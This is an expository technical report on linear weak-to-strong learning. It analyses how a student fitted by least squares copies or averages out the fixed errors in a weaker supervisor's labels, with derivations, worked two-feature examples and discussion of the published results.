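# Structured Supervisor Errors and Independent Label Noise in Linear Weak-to-Strong Models

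## Three kinds of error in a supervisor's labels

Weak-to-strong learning trains a machine-learning model, the student, on labels from a less capable model, the supervisor (many papers say "teacher"). A pseudo-label is a label that the supervisor produces for an input whose true label the student never gets. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the setting as a stand-in for the future problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves, and reported that students consistently outperformed their supervisors.

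That result is odd because the training rewards agreement with the labels even when they are wrong. Any explanation has to account for what happens to the supervisor's mistakes. Statisticians often treat label errors as random noise, independent for each label, that averages out with enough data. But a trained model that mislabels an input gives it the same wrong label every time. Burns and colleagues call such errors "instance-dependent" and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform label noise.

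A supervisor's own errors can do more or less damage than random errors at the same rate. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) compares classifiers trained on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that relates medical images to text, with classifiers trained on true labels corrupted at random to the same error rate. On two benchmarks, PCAM and ISIC 2019, BiomedCLIP's errors lowered AUC (a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.08 to 0.20 more than random errors did. On a set of chest X-rays, they lowered it by 0.027 to 0.044 less. The error rate alone therefore does not determine what a student learns. In linear regression, which is much simpler than image classification, one can work out exactly what does.

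### The linear setting

The target is a function f: for an input x, f(x) is the number that a perfect model would predict. Training the supervisor takes n examples, each an input together with a noisy measurement of its target value, y = f(x) + z, where z has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of x. Least squares then selects the supervisor g, the function within the supervisor's reach that has the smallest total squared deviation from the n measurements. The supervisor error is

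e(x) = g(x) − f(x), so that g = f + e.

In the second stage, one draws N new inputs from the same distribution, computes g at each, and fits the student to the results, again by least squares. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) set out this two-stage procedure clearly in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using m for the number of pseudo-labels (N here). The student is trained only on the supervisor's predictions, without target values, z, or any of the n original examples. Both models are scored by mean squared error against f. The gain is the supervisor's error minus the student's, so a positive gain means the student has a lower error than the model it was trained to imitate.

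Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, also write g = f + e and assume nothing further about e, so it may have a nonzero average and may be related to the input. This is the right place to start, because treating e as noise would rule out both possibilities.

### Projection, in a picture with two features

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of features, which are numbers computed from the input. Training sets the weights but doesn't change the features. A model's feature space is the set of all functions it can produce by changing its weights. S denotes the student's feature space.

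Suppose each input has two independent numbers, a and b, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. (This example and its calculations are illustrative and don't come from any paper.) Any function of the form pa + qb corresponds to a point (p, q) on a plane. Its mean square is p² + q², because a² and b² each average 1 and ab averages 0. The difference between two such functions has the same form, so by Pythagoras' theorem their mean squared error is the squared distance between their points.

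Let the target be f = 2a, the point (2, 0). Suppose the supervisor's only feature is the sum a + b, so it cannot separate a from b. Its feature space is the diagonal line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), which does not contain the target. The best available supervisor is the target's projection onto this line, the point where a perpendicular from the target meets it. This is the nearest point on the line to the target, (1, 1), which represents the function a + b. The error is then (a + b) − 2a = b − a, with a mean square of 2. The supervisor correctly predicts 2 when a = 1 and b = 1, but it predicts 0 when a = 1 and b = −1, where the correct value is still 2.

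For the student, P likewise projects a function onto S, and Q = I − P gives the remainder. If the student's only feature is a, then S is the horizontal axis, P keeps the a-part of any function on the sheet, and Q keeps the b-part.

Two functions with mean zero are uncorrelated when their product averages to zero, which means they are at right angles on the sheet. The remainder from a projection is always at right angles to the space projected onto, so b − a is uncorrelated with the supervisor's feature a + b. But b − a is correlated with a, because (b − a)a averages −1. An error can therefore be uncorrelated with all of the supervisor's features and still correlate with the student's, which is easy to miss when a paper describes the errors only as "uncorrelated".

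### Independent noise, estimation error and misspecification error

Independent label noise is random error drawn separately for each label and unrelated to the input, like the jitter of a measuring instrument. The student's labels in the setting above contain none of it, because g is fixed after training and always returns the same number for the same input.

Misspecification error is the part of e that remains with unlimited training data, because the supervisor's features cannot express the target. In the picture, it is b − a. Every well-trained supervisor whose only feature is a + b has exactly this error, regardless of who trained it or on which examples.

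Estimation error is the part that comes from the supervisor's finite, noisy training set. With n examples, least squares lands on c(a + b) for some c near 1. Say that c comes out at 1.1. The supervisor error is then

e = (b − a) + 0.1(a + b),

where the first bracket is misspecification error and 0.1(a + b) is estimation error. Another n examples would have given another c.

Estimation error causes most of the confusion because it has a random origin. The disturbances z in the supervisor's training labels are independent label noise, but training turns them into a wrong value of c. After that, the mistake is a fixed function of the input. Zeinalpour and Najafi write that too many pseudo-labels let a student "inherit the teacher's noise", but this "noise" is estimation error, which is fixed before the student's training begins.

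Nor does all estimation error come from z. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, calculate the expected error of a least-squares supervisor with normally distributed features. Write d for the dimension of its feature space and ρ for the mean square of its misspecification error. For n larger than d + 1, the supervisor's expected mean squared error is

ρ + ρd/(n − d − 1) + σ²d/(n − d − 1).

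The last term comes from noise in the training labels. The middle term would remain even with perfect labels, because in a finite sample the part of the target that the supervisor cannot express correlates slightly by chance with the supervisor's features, and least squares adjusts the weights to fit that correlation. Dong and colleagues correctly count the middle term as bias under their definition, in which variance is only the part due to z. But the term depends on which inputs were in the training set, so here it is part of the estimation error. In the two-feature example, d = 1 and ρ = 2. With σ² = 2 and n = 102, the expected error is 2 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 2.04 (own calculation).

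Three tests tell the errors apart.

| | Request the same label twice | Retrain the supervisor on new examples | Give the supervisor unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent label noise | changes | changes, as on any new request | remains, if something adds noise at labelling |
| Estimation error | stays the same | changes | disappears |
| Misspecification error | stays the same | stays the same | remains |

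The first test shows whether a supervisor is what the theory of learning from queries calls "persistent". In *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017), a persistent teacher is one that returns the same answer however often the learner repeats the question. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) handles errors that are not persistent by repeating each query until the correct answer is established with high probability, but repetition does not help against a persistent error. Some supervisors can make both kinds of error. For example, when a language model samples its answers at random, they vary around an average. The variation is independent noise, but the average itself can be persistently wrong.

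Retraining has to use new examples, because least squares on the old ones returns the same supervisor with the same estimation error. The unlimited-data test cannot be run exactly, but one can approximate it by plotting the supervisor's error against n and looking for the level at which it flattens. In the example, the expected error is 2.4 at n = 12 and 2.04 at n = 102, and it never falls below 2.

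When the number of training examples, n, is smaller than the number of features, many weightings fit the training data perfectly, and the standard choice is the one with the smallest weights. Every retrained supervisor's predictions then tend to be too small. More data would remove this shrinkage, so it is not misspecification error, but retraining at the same n does not reveal it. The problem does not arise when n is well above the number of features.

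### What averaging can remove

Averaging k repeated labels for the same input divides the variance of independent noise by k. It leaves e exactly where it was.

Averaging the predictions of several supervisors, each trained on its own examples, reduces estimation error. With K such supervisors in the two-feature example, the mean squared estimation error falls from 0.04 to 0.04/K (own calculation). The misspecification error b − a does not change, because all K supervisors share it, so the average prediction approaches the wrong function, a + b, as K grows.

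The student's least-squares fit averages over inputs, which works well against independent noise. Dong and colleagues note that the resulting error in the student shrinks in proportion to the dimension of the student's feature space divided by N. It is less clear whether averaging helps against a fixed error e. A larger N does not make e smaller at any single input, so it can help only if errors at different inputs cancel in the fit. The definitions of estimation error and misspecification error do not determine whether they do.

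### Why a fixed error can behave like noise at all

Published results appear to conflict. Dong and colleagues argue that when the two models' features barely overlap, "the error in weak supervision can be viewed as independent label noise". They assume that misspecification error is small compared with the noise in the supervisor's training labels, so estimation error dominates. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study a supervisor that learns from the whole population of inputs, so its only error is misspecification error. A student trained without early stopping then replicates the supervisor's mistakes. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, also study an optimally trained supervisor. It would be a mistake to conclude from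 these papers that estimation error averages out and misspecification error gets copied.

Although g(x) is fixed for a given input, the student's training still has randomness to average, because the inputs themselves are random. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) explains this for regression in general. It divides whatever a linear fit misses into noise, which varies even when the input is held fixed, and "nonlinearity", which is a fixed function of the input. In its noise-free example, two data sets of five points each lie exactly on the same curve, but their least-squares lines differ because the points fall at different places along the curve. If the curve is itself a straight line, the two fits coincide.

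For a student, the supervisor g is that curve. Buja and colleagues point out that noise is uncorrelated with every function of the input, whereas nonlinearity is uncorrelated only with the features in the regression. Adding a feature may therefore make some of what looked like noise predictable.

The two-feature example shows both behaviours (own calculation). A well-trained supervisor labels every input a + b. The student has only the feature a, and b is normal with variance 1 and independent of a. The student's data are therefore indistinguishable from a line of slope 1 with independent label noise, even though the input fully determines the labels and the supervisor's error, b − a, is pure misspecification error. As N grows, the b in that error averages out but the −a remains, so more pseudo-labels bring the student closer to a slope of 1 instead of the true slope of 2.

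## How a least-squares student splits a fixed error

A student whose only feature is a keeps the −a in the error b − a and averages out the b. Every least-squares student splits the supervisor's error into a part it keeps and a part it averages out, for any target and supervisor, and a short calculation gives the size of each part.

### With unlimited pseudo-labels

Write ‖h‖² for the mean square of a function h over the inputs. Given unlimited pseudo-labels, least squares picks the function in S nearest to g, which is the projection Pg. Projecting a sum gives the sum of the projections, so

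Pg = Pf + Pe.

Perfect labels would have taught the student Pf. The supervisor's mistakes add Pe. The target is f = Pf + Qf, so the student misses it by Pe − Qf. Since Pe lies in S and Qf is at right angles to S, Pythagoras' theorem gives the student's risk, meaning its mean squared error against f:

student's risk = ‖Qf‖² + ‖Pe‖².

The supervisor's risk is ‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖². Subtracting the student's risk from it leaves

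gain = ‖Qe‖² − ‖Qf‖².

Li and Cai prove these identities for any fixed e. Pe is the copied part of the supervisor error, and Qe is the averaged part. ‖Qf‖² is the error from features the student lacks, which would remain even with perfect labels.

In the two-feature example, where f = 2a and g = a + b, the student with feature a has Qf = 0, Pe = −a and Qe = b. Its risk is 1, while the supervisor's is 2. A student with only feature b, trained on the same labels with the same errors, learns the function b. It misses the target by b − 2a and has a risk of 5, so the gain is 1 − 4 = −3 (own calculation).

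The copied error cancels out of the gain because it adds the same amount to both models' risk. A supervisor that predicts 12a + b when the target is 2a has a risk of 101, and the student with feature a has a risk of 100. The gain is 1, as before, even though this student has copied an error of 10a (own calculation). A positive gain is therefore not evidence that the student copied little of the supervisor's error.

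All of this relies on the student being a projection. Li and Cai show that for other linear learners, such as ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, the risk generally includes a cross term between the supervisor's error and the learner's own bias.

### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Suppose the student can express the target, so that Qf = 0. The gain is then ‖Qe‖². In this case Qe is also equal to Qg = g − Pg, the difference between the supervisor's predictions and the student's, so

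gain = ‖g − Pg‖².

When S contains f, the student's mean squared error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the mean squared disagreement between them. One can measure this disagreement on fresh inputs without true labels, but the measurement does not show whether S contains f.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the disagreement the "misfit" and prove a more general result. Their student chooses from a convex set of functions, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. A linear feature space is convex, but so is a feature space with a cap on the weights. If the set contains the target (they call this realizability) and the student finds the function in it that is nearest to g over the whole distribution of inputs, then

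student's risk ≤ supervisor's risk − misfit.

The theorem places no condition on how the supervisor came by its errors.

The proof is geometric. The student learns s, the function in the set closest to g. Because the set is convex, it contains the line segment from s to the target f. If the angle at s between the directions to g and f were less than 90 degrees, a small step from s towards f would give a function closer to g, which contradicts the definition of s. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from g to f is at least the sum of the squared distances from s to g and from s to f. If the set is a linear space, it also contains the continuation of the line beyond s, away from f. The same argument then rules out angles above 90 degrees, so the inequality becomes an equality.

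The gain and the misfit can differ if the student's weights are capped (own calculation). Let the target be a and the supervisor 3a + b, with a risk of 5. An ordinary least-squares student with feature a learns 3a. Its risk is 4, and the gain and the misfit are both 1. If the student's weight cannot exceed 2, it learns 2a, with a risk of 1. The gain is then 4 and the misfit 2, because the cap also removes some of the error that an unrestricted student would copy.

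Without convexity, the guarantee can fail badly. For example, if a student can choose only 2a or 5a, the target is 2a and the supervisor predicts 3.6a, the student picks 5a because it is nearer to the supervisor's prediction. The student's risk is then 9, while the supervisor's is 2.56 (own calculation). Charikar and colleagues tested milder departures from convexity by passing the student's linear output through a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function, and found that the misfit still tracked the gain.

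Realizability matters more for linear students, since their function sets are always convex. When S does not contain f, the general relation is

gain = ‖Qg‖² − 2⟨Qf, Qg⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the average of the product (own derivation from the formulas above). For the student that has only b, the misfit is 1 and the gain is −3, so a large disagreement can accompany a loss. The correction is at most twice the product of the two root mean squares. If ‖Qf‖² is a small number ε, the correction therefore shrinks in proportion to √ε, as does the corresponding error term in a second theorem by Charikar and colleagues, which drops realizability.

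Their experiments on synthetic data followed the formula closely. The target used features from a random five-layer network, the supervisor used features from a pretrained two-layer network, and the student used features from a pretrained eight-layer network. The supervisor and student each fitted a linear layer for each of 100 new tasks. On each task, the gain was almost exactly the misfit. When the two pretrained networks were swapped, the student did worse than its supervisor by about the misfit. The general relation explains this reversal. If the supervisor is nearly perfect, e is close to zero, Qg is close to Qf, and the gain is close to −‖Qf‖², which is about minus the misfit.

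The same reversal appeared without any swap when they pretrained both networks on 5 tasks of 250 examples each instead of 10 tasks of 2,000. With so little data, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one, so using a bigger student does not guarantee that Qf is small.

The fit is looser on real data. Charikar and colleagues trained a linear layer on features from MolBERT, a language model for molecules, using labels from eight smaller supervisors. On Lipop, which measures how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the student's risk exceeded the supervisor's risk minus the misfit for all eight, by 0.04 to 0.17, where the risks were about 1.1. On ESOL, which measures solubility in water, that difference was negative for four of the eight, although a squared error cannot be negative. They took this to suggest that the error terms in their second theorem are not negligible.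 Still, picking the supervisor with the smallest difference gave the best student on both data sets. On a third, FreeSolv, the same rule gave a student with a risk of 5.0, while the best student had 3.8.

Charikar and colleagues argue that the distinction between random and correlated errors does not arise in their setting, since under realizability any misfit moves the student towards the truth. They are right about the direction, but the amount of misfit depends entirely on the kind of error. Two supervisors can have the same risk while one has all its error in S and the other has none there, and the student can improve only on the second.

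### With a finite number of pseudo-labels

Let the student have d_s features, written as a column φ, and let r = Qg be the residual, the part of the supervisor that the student cannot represent. Each of the N labels is then Pg + r. Pg is a weighted sum of the features, so least squares recovers it exactly from d_s or more inputs in general position. Least squares also fits the chance correlations between r and the features, so the student learns Pg + δ, where δ is the fit to r alone.

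The copied part is therefore present in full at every N, and more labels only remove δ.

The whole residual Qg = Qf + Qe acts as noise, because the student fits g and cannot separate the target from the error. Qf and Qe can reinforce each other or cancel. They cancel completely when the supervisor's prediction lies in S. The labels then contain no residual to average out, and the student reproduces g. Furtlehner (2022), in *Free Dynamics of Feature Learning Processes*, treats ordinary regression on true labels similarly. His analysis increases the label-noise variance by the mean square of the part of the signal that the model cannot express, provided the input components behind that part are uncorrelated with those the model uses.

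The cost has an exact formula when the features are Gaussian with mean zero, the student has no intercept, and r has mean zero and is independent of the features. (This derivation is the report's own, from standard results.) Fix the N feature columns. The residuals are then N independent draws with variance ‖r‖², so the fitted weights scatter around the right ones with covariance ‖r‖²(Σφφᵀ)⁻¹, where the sum runs over the sample. Let C = E[φφᵀ] be the covariance matrix of the features. For Gaussian features, the average of (Σφφᵀ)⁻¹ is C⁻¹/(N − d_s − 1). A weight error w adds wᵀCw to the risk, and averaging over everything gives

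added risk = ‖Qg‖² d_s/(N − d_s − 1), for N > d_s + 1.

Independent label noise of variance ‖Qg‖² would add exactly the same amount. The two-feature example, where the residual is b, illustrates this. The same calculation applies to the supervisor's own training. The middle term in the formula by Dong and colleagues is the error due to the part of the target that the supervisor's features cannot express. The residual also acts as noise when the student is trained by stochastic gradient descent, though with a different factor.

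If the student can express the target, the gain with N labels becomes

gain = ‖Qe‖² (1 − d_s/(N − d_s − 1)),

which is positive exactly when N exceeds 2d_s + 1 (own calculation). A student with 50 features needs at least 102 pseudo-labels before it can expect to beat its supervisor, however the supervisor's error divides. With 60 labels its added risk is 50/9, or about 5.6 times, the mean square of the error it is meant to be averaging out. "Averaged" is a fair description only when N is much larger than d_s.

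With a finite N, the misfit also overstates the gain by twice the added risk, because the added risk raises both the student's risk and its disagreement with the supervisor (own calculation). This may explain part of the shortfall in the molecular experiments, where the student fitted weights for 768 features.

### Errors that are uncorrelated but not independent

The formula above assumes that r is independent of the student's features, but a projection guarantees only that r is uncorrelated with them. The difference can be large when r is a fixed function of the input. If the student's features determine the input, as the feature x does when the input is the number x, then r is a function of those features and cannot be independent of them unless it is constant.

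For large N one can still work out the cost. The weight error is (Σφφᵀ)⁻¹Σφr. The first sum is close to NC. In the second, each φr has mean zero, because r is uncorrelated with the features, and covariance E[r²φφᵀ]. Putting the two together, the expected squared distance between the student and Pg is, to first order,

trace(C⁻¹ E[r²φφᵀ])/N,

where "first order" means that the formula leaves out terms that shrink faster than 1/N (own derivation). When r is independent of φ, the expectation factors into ‖r‖²C and the cost becomes ‖r‖² d_s/N, in line with the exact formula.

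This expression belongs to the "sandwich" family of variance formulas, which place a matrix like E[r²φφᵀ] between two copies of C⁻¹. Statisticians mostly know the sandwich as a way to handle noise whose variance changes with the input. Buja and colleagues point to a less well-known result in White's *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980), that the sandwich remains correct for large samples even when the true relationship is not linear. This result applies to the student because its residual contains no noise, only nonlinearity relative to its features.

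Let h = φᵀC⁻¹φ, which measures how far an input lies from zero relative to the spread of the features and has average d_s. To first order, the student's added error is the average of r²h, divided by N. Inputs with large h have the most influence on a least-squares fit, so supervisor error concentrated there adds more than independent noise of the same variance, and supervisor error concentrated where h is small adds less. To first order, the noise formula requires only that r² and h be uncorrelated, not that the supervisor's error be independent of the input.

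If the supervisor error also has a copied part, δ can have a nonzero average of order 1/N that adds to the copied part or partly offsets it. The student's risk then includes another term of the same order as the sandwich. Under independence, the average of δ is zero.

The error in the noise formula has no general limit. Buja and colleagues compare the true large-sample variance of a fitted weight with the variance implied by the usual noise assumptions, and show that the ratio can be anything from zero to infinity. In their regression of homelessness on six features of 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones. Those data surely contain uneven noise as well as nonlinearity, so the range does not isolate the effect of a fixed residual, but it does show that errors of this size occur in ordinary data.

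### The same error size in six forms

The student has one standard normal feature x and no intercept, can express the target, and is fitted to N = 100 pseudo-labels. Every error below has a mean square of 0.36, so the supervisors would look equally accurate. All figures were calculated for this report.

| Error in the labels | Student's risk, unlimited N | Student's risk, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6x | 0.36 | 0.36 |
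| 0.6u, where u is an independent standard normal feature that the student lacks | 0 | 0.0037 |
| Independent label noise of variance 0.36 | 0 | 0.0037 |
| 0.42(x² − 1) | 0 | 0.018 to first order |
| +0.6 where x is more than 0.67 from zero, −0.6 elsewhere | 0 | 0.0036 to first order |
| 0.79 exp(−x²/2), a bump around zero | 0 | 0.0012 to first order |

The error 0.6x lies in S, so the student copies all of it and the gain is zero at any N. The error 0.6u lies entirely outside S and leaves the student with a squared error of 0.36/98, or about 0.0037, the same as independent noise does.

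The error proportional to x² − 1 looks harmless by the usual check. It has mean zero and is uncorrelated with x, because the average of x³ − x is zero. But it is largest where x is largest. At x = 3 the supervisor is off by 3.4, and that input has nine times the pull of an input at x = 1. The average of x²(x² − 1)² is 15 − 6 + 1 = 10, while the average of (x² − 1)² is 2, so the cost is five times that of independent noise, 5 × 0.36/100 = 0.018. For normal inputs one can also find the exact value,

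0.18 × [15N/((N + 2)(N + 4)) − 6/(N + 2) + 1/(N − 2)],

which is 0.0167 at N = 100, or about 4.5 times the cost of independent noise. The first-order figure is slightly too high because an extreme input also enlarges the sum of squares by which least squares divides.

The last two rows show that an error's dependence on x need not do any harm. An error that is either +0.6 or −0.6, as determined by x, adds as much to the student's error as noise does, to first order, because its square is constant. The bump adds a third as much as noise. It is positive everywhere, so this supervisor overestimates every target value, but the student still averages the error away because a function symmetric around zero is uncorrelated with x.

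These differences between averaged errors matter less than a small copied part. If an error with mean square 0.36 has a correlation of 0.1 with x, the student copies 1% of the mean square, or 0.0036. This is about as much as the averaged part adds to the student's risk with N = 100 pseudo-labels. At N = 10,000, the averaged part adds only about 0.00004, while the copied part is still 0.0036 and accounts for nearly all of the risk (own calculation).

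The values in the table also depend on the student's features. If the student is given a constant and x² as additional features, S expands to include the error 0.42(x² − 1). The student's risk then rises more than twentyfold, from 0.0167 to 0.36, even though the supervisor, labels and target are unchanged and the new student can express everything the old one could.

### Noisy regression as a limit of noiseless regression

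So far a fixed error has sometimes behaved like noise. One can also rewrite noise as part of a fixed target. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, start from a linear regression with noisy labels, y = βᵀx + ξ, and add a feature to x equal to √t·ξ, where t is a small positive number. They give this feature the weight 1/√t. The feature times its weight equals ξ for any t, so the labels are now an exact linear function of the enlarged input, but the target has a very large weight on a very small feature.

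As t shrinks to zero, ridge regression on the enlarged problem approaches ridge regression on the original noisy one. Using the tiny feature would require a weight near 1/√t, and the penalty on that weight grows without bound, so the fit leaves the feature unused, and its contribution acts as noise.

The limit holds for every fixed positive penalty. Wei and colleagues extend it to a penalty of zero only when there are more features than examples. The students considered here use plain least squares with more examples than features, so the extension does not cover them. For any t above zero, such a student would learn the large weight, reproduce ξ exactly and never approach the noisy problem (own observation). The equivalence holds for this student only if the feature is absent, as u is in the table.

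The construction requires only that ξ be uncorrelated with x, so it covers misspecification as well as noise, but the guarantees for misspecification are weaker. Wei and colleagues predict test error using a random-matrix approximation, which they want to carry over from the original problem to the enlarged one. When ξ averages zero at every x and satisfies a condition on its moments, the rewriting adds an inaccuracy that shrinks roughly like 1/√N. When ξ may depend on x in an arbitrary way, their bound on the inaccuracy depends on the size of ξ and does not improve with N. The difference between uncorrelated and truly noise-like errors therefore also matters in this quite different kind of analysis.

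They prefer the noiseless form because image collections such as CIFAR-10 have very few wrong labels, yet regressions on them show effects that many theories attribute to label noise. Using features from large image-recognition networks, they predicted test error from training error with a classical formula, generalised cross-validation, which they justify in the noiseless model. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true value in both absolute and relative terms. In high dimensions, then, a regression can look noisy even when its labels contain almost no noise, because the target has components that the learner cannot yet fit. A weak-to-strong student's target is the supervisor, so any component of g that the student cannot yet fit, correct or mistaken, acts as noise in its training.

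## A student that has all the supervisor's features

Features are nested when the student's feature space S contains the supervisor's, as one would expect of a "stronger" model. The supervisor's prediction g then lies in S, so the labels leave no residual to average out.

### Exact copying

The supervisor is g = w_gᵀφ, where φ is the column vector of the student's d_s features. If the supervisor uses only some of those features, w_g has zeros for the rest. The student gets N inputs with their labels g(x₁), …, g(x_N) and fits its weights w by minimizing the sum of (wᵀφ(x_i) − g(x_i))².

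Setting w = w_g makes every squared term zero, so w_g is a minimizer. Any other minimizer must also make every term zero, so (w − w_g)ᵀφ(x_i) = 0 at each of the N inputs. For Gaussian features, once N reaches d_s, the vectors φ(x_i) span all d_s dimensions with probability one. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so w = w_g. The student therefore equals the supervisor on every input, including those neither model has seen, and the gain is zero. More pseudo-labels do not change this result, because w_g already satisfies the equations they add.

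The proof doesn't use the target f or the origin of the error. In the two-feature example, a student with both a and b could express the target 2a perfectly. The supervisor a + b labels the input a = 1, b = 1 with 2 and the input a = 1, b = −1 with 0. Only the weights (1, 1) fit both labels, so two examples are enough for the student to learn the supervisor's misspecification error. If finite training data had made the supervisor 1.1(a + b), the labels would be 2.2 and 0, and the student would copy the estimation error as well. Under the supervisor a + b, adding b to a student that has only a raises its risk from 1 to 2 (own calculation).

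Independent noise behaves differently even when it sits on top of the same labels. Suppose that something adds a fresh random error of variance τ² to each label. With Gaussian features, the noise adds the term from the previous section, and the student's expected risk is

‖e‖² + τ² d_s/(N − d_s − 1), for N > d_s + 1.

With τ² = 2 and N = 103, the student with both features has an expected risk of 2 + 0.04 = 2.04 (own calculation), while the labels have a mean squared error of 4. The student is far more accurate than its labels but slightly less accurate than the supervisor, and no number of labels would make it more accurate than the supervisor on average.

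### A test with language-model features

Burns and colleagues built this case in an appendix to their 2023 paper, using linear classifiers instead of regression. They ran SciQ, a collection of science questions, through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal activations, a list of d numbers per question. They defined classifiers M_k that each use only the first k numbers, so a classifier with a larger k can reproduce any classifier with a smaller one. They trained the supervisors on 10,000 examples and used them to assign hard labels (the predicted class only) to the remaining 13,000.

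Students trained on such a supervisor's labels were not much more accurate on the test set than the supervisor. They agreed with the supervisor considerably more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. For comparison, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped true labels until their accuracy matched the supervisors'. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. In a third version, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped various fractions of M_300's labels. A student with all d features then came close to M_300's accuracy, as the formula above would suggest, because the random flips averaged out and M_300's mistakes stayed.

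Each supervisor lacked some features and learned from a finite sample, so its mistakes came from both misspecification and estimation error. The experiment does not separate the two, but the proof gives no reason to expect a difference.

Agreement did not quite reach 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to finite data and a light penalty on large weights. Hard labels probably also reduce agreement (own observation). A real-valued label gives one equation for the student's weights, and d_s equations determine them. A hard label only restricts the weights to one side of a boundary, and any finite number of these restrictions leaves a range of weights that fit. Exact copying at N = d_s therefore requires the supervisor's raw predictions.

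The same appendix contains a more drastic version with fine-tuned language models. Burns and colleagues appended the supervisor's answer to every prompt, worded as somebody's opinion. In linear terms, this adds g to the student's features, so g is in S whatever the other features are. They took the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels, and measured what share of it the student trained by the supervisor closed. This share was about 0.2 on the original tasks and 0.002 with the supervisor's answer in the prompt. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the share to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but only to 0.046 on average on the modified ones.

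### Do larger students copy more?

Enlarging a linear student's feature space can only increase the copied part ‖Pe‖². With unlimited labels, a larger student should therefore copy at least as much of the supervisor error as a smaller one. Burns and colleagues likewise expected that ordinary training on infinitely many weak labels would produce perfect imitation.

Burns and colleagues found in their fine-tuning experiments that larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did. This surprised them because the larger students had more capacity and the experiments did not use early stopping. Agreement over all test inputs was still high, often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students copied some mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited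 fine-tuning data. Charikar and colleagues regard the link between disagreement and gain in these experiments as support for their misfit result.

Later measurements are less clear. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), agreement under plain fine-tuning ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90 across student sizes, and the paper concludes that larger models stay close to their supervisors without further techniques. But this figure covers all test inputs, including those the supervisor gets right, so it does not contradict the finding about mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between supervisor and student before weak-to-strong training, for 12 pairs of open-weight models on 15 tasks, to see whether it predicts the gain. Li and Cai cite this work as evidence that the match between the two models matters beyond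 the supervisor's accuracy. Researchers at EleutherAI also found the gain outside OpenAI's models, consistently across 21 language datasets with Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, so fine-tuned students clearly do not usually copy their supervisors completely.

A more direct test is to keep the models fixed and increase the number of labels. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the outputs of other language models, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (word fragments). Students larger than their teachers outperformed them only when trained on a limited number of tokens. With enough tokens, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues give the nested-features explanation, that the larger student can represent the teacher's function and will learn it from enough examples. They add that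 this explains only why the student ends up matching the teacher, not why it does better before then.

In linear models, a temporary gain of this kind may occur either because the student has too few labels to copy the supervisor completely or because something in its training limits its weights.

### Too few pseudo-labels

Case I in Zeinalpour and Najafi isolates the effect of the number of pseudo-labels, N. The supervisor and student have the same d features, and both are fitted by least squares, using the smallest weights when many sets of weights fit exactly. A student with d or more pseudo-labels copies the supervisor exactly, so it can outperform the supervisor only if N < d.

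When the student has fewer labels than features, the labels determine the supervisor's weight vector only within the span of the N inputs. Changing the student's weights in a direction orthogonal to all the inputs doesn't affect the fit, and the minimum-norm rule sets the orthogonal component to zero. The student's weights are therefore the supervisor's weights projected onto the span of the inputs. This projection, here called Π, acts on weights and depends on the sample, unlike P, which acts on functions.

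#### Features of equal variance

Let the features be independent and normal with variance 1, and let β be the true weights and δ the supervisor's error in them, so that the supervisor has weights β + δ. (This calculation is the report's own.) The student's weight error is

Π(β + δ) − β = Πδ − (I − Π)β.

The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add. All directions are equally likely for the inputs, so Π keeps a fraction N/d of any fixed vector's squared length on average. The student's expected risk is therefore

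(N/d)‖δ‖² + (1 − N/d)‖β‖²,

and subtracting it from the supervisor's risk ‖δ‖² gives

expected gain = (1 − N/d)(‖δ‖² − ‖β‖²).

A model that always predicts zero has risk ‖β‖². The student can therefore expect a gain only if its supervisor's risk is higher than that, and even then the gain is largest at N = 0, when the student has learned nothing. Zeinalpour and Najafi state that, without a penalty, equal variances rule out any gain. This is right in their setting, where the signal grows with the number of features and the label noise does not, so the supervisor always does better than predicting zero.

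In the two-feature example, suppose a student has both features and a single pseudo-label. If its input lies along the a-axis, the student learns a and has a risk of 1. If the input has a = b, it learns a + b and has a risk of 2. If the input lies along the b-axis, it learns b and has a risk of 5. If a = −b, the label is zero, so the student predicts zero everywhere and has a risk of 4. The average risk over these four evenly spaced directions is 3, which matches the formula's average over all directions, ½ × 2 + ½ × 4. The student can beat its supervisor for some input directions, but on average it loses more signal than error.

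#### Features of unequal variance

The result changes when some features vary much more than others. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the i-th feature have variance i^(−α). They show that the projection keeps a fraction of every direction, strictly between 0 and 1, that these fractions add up to N, and that they are larger for high-variance directions. In their model the true weights are equally large on average for all features, so most of the signal is in the high-variance ones. The supervisor's error from noise is spread much more evenly, so a shortage of labels can remove more error than signal.

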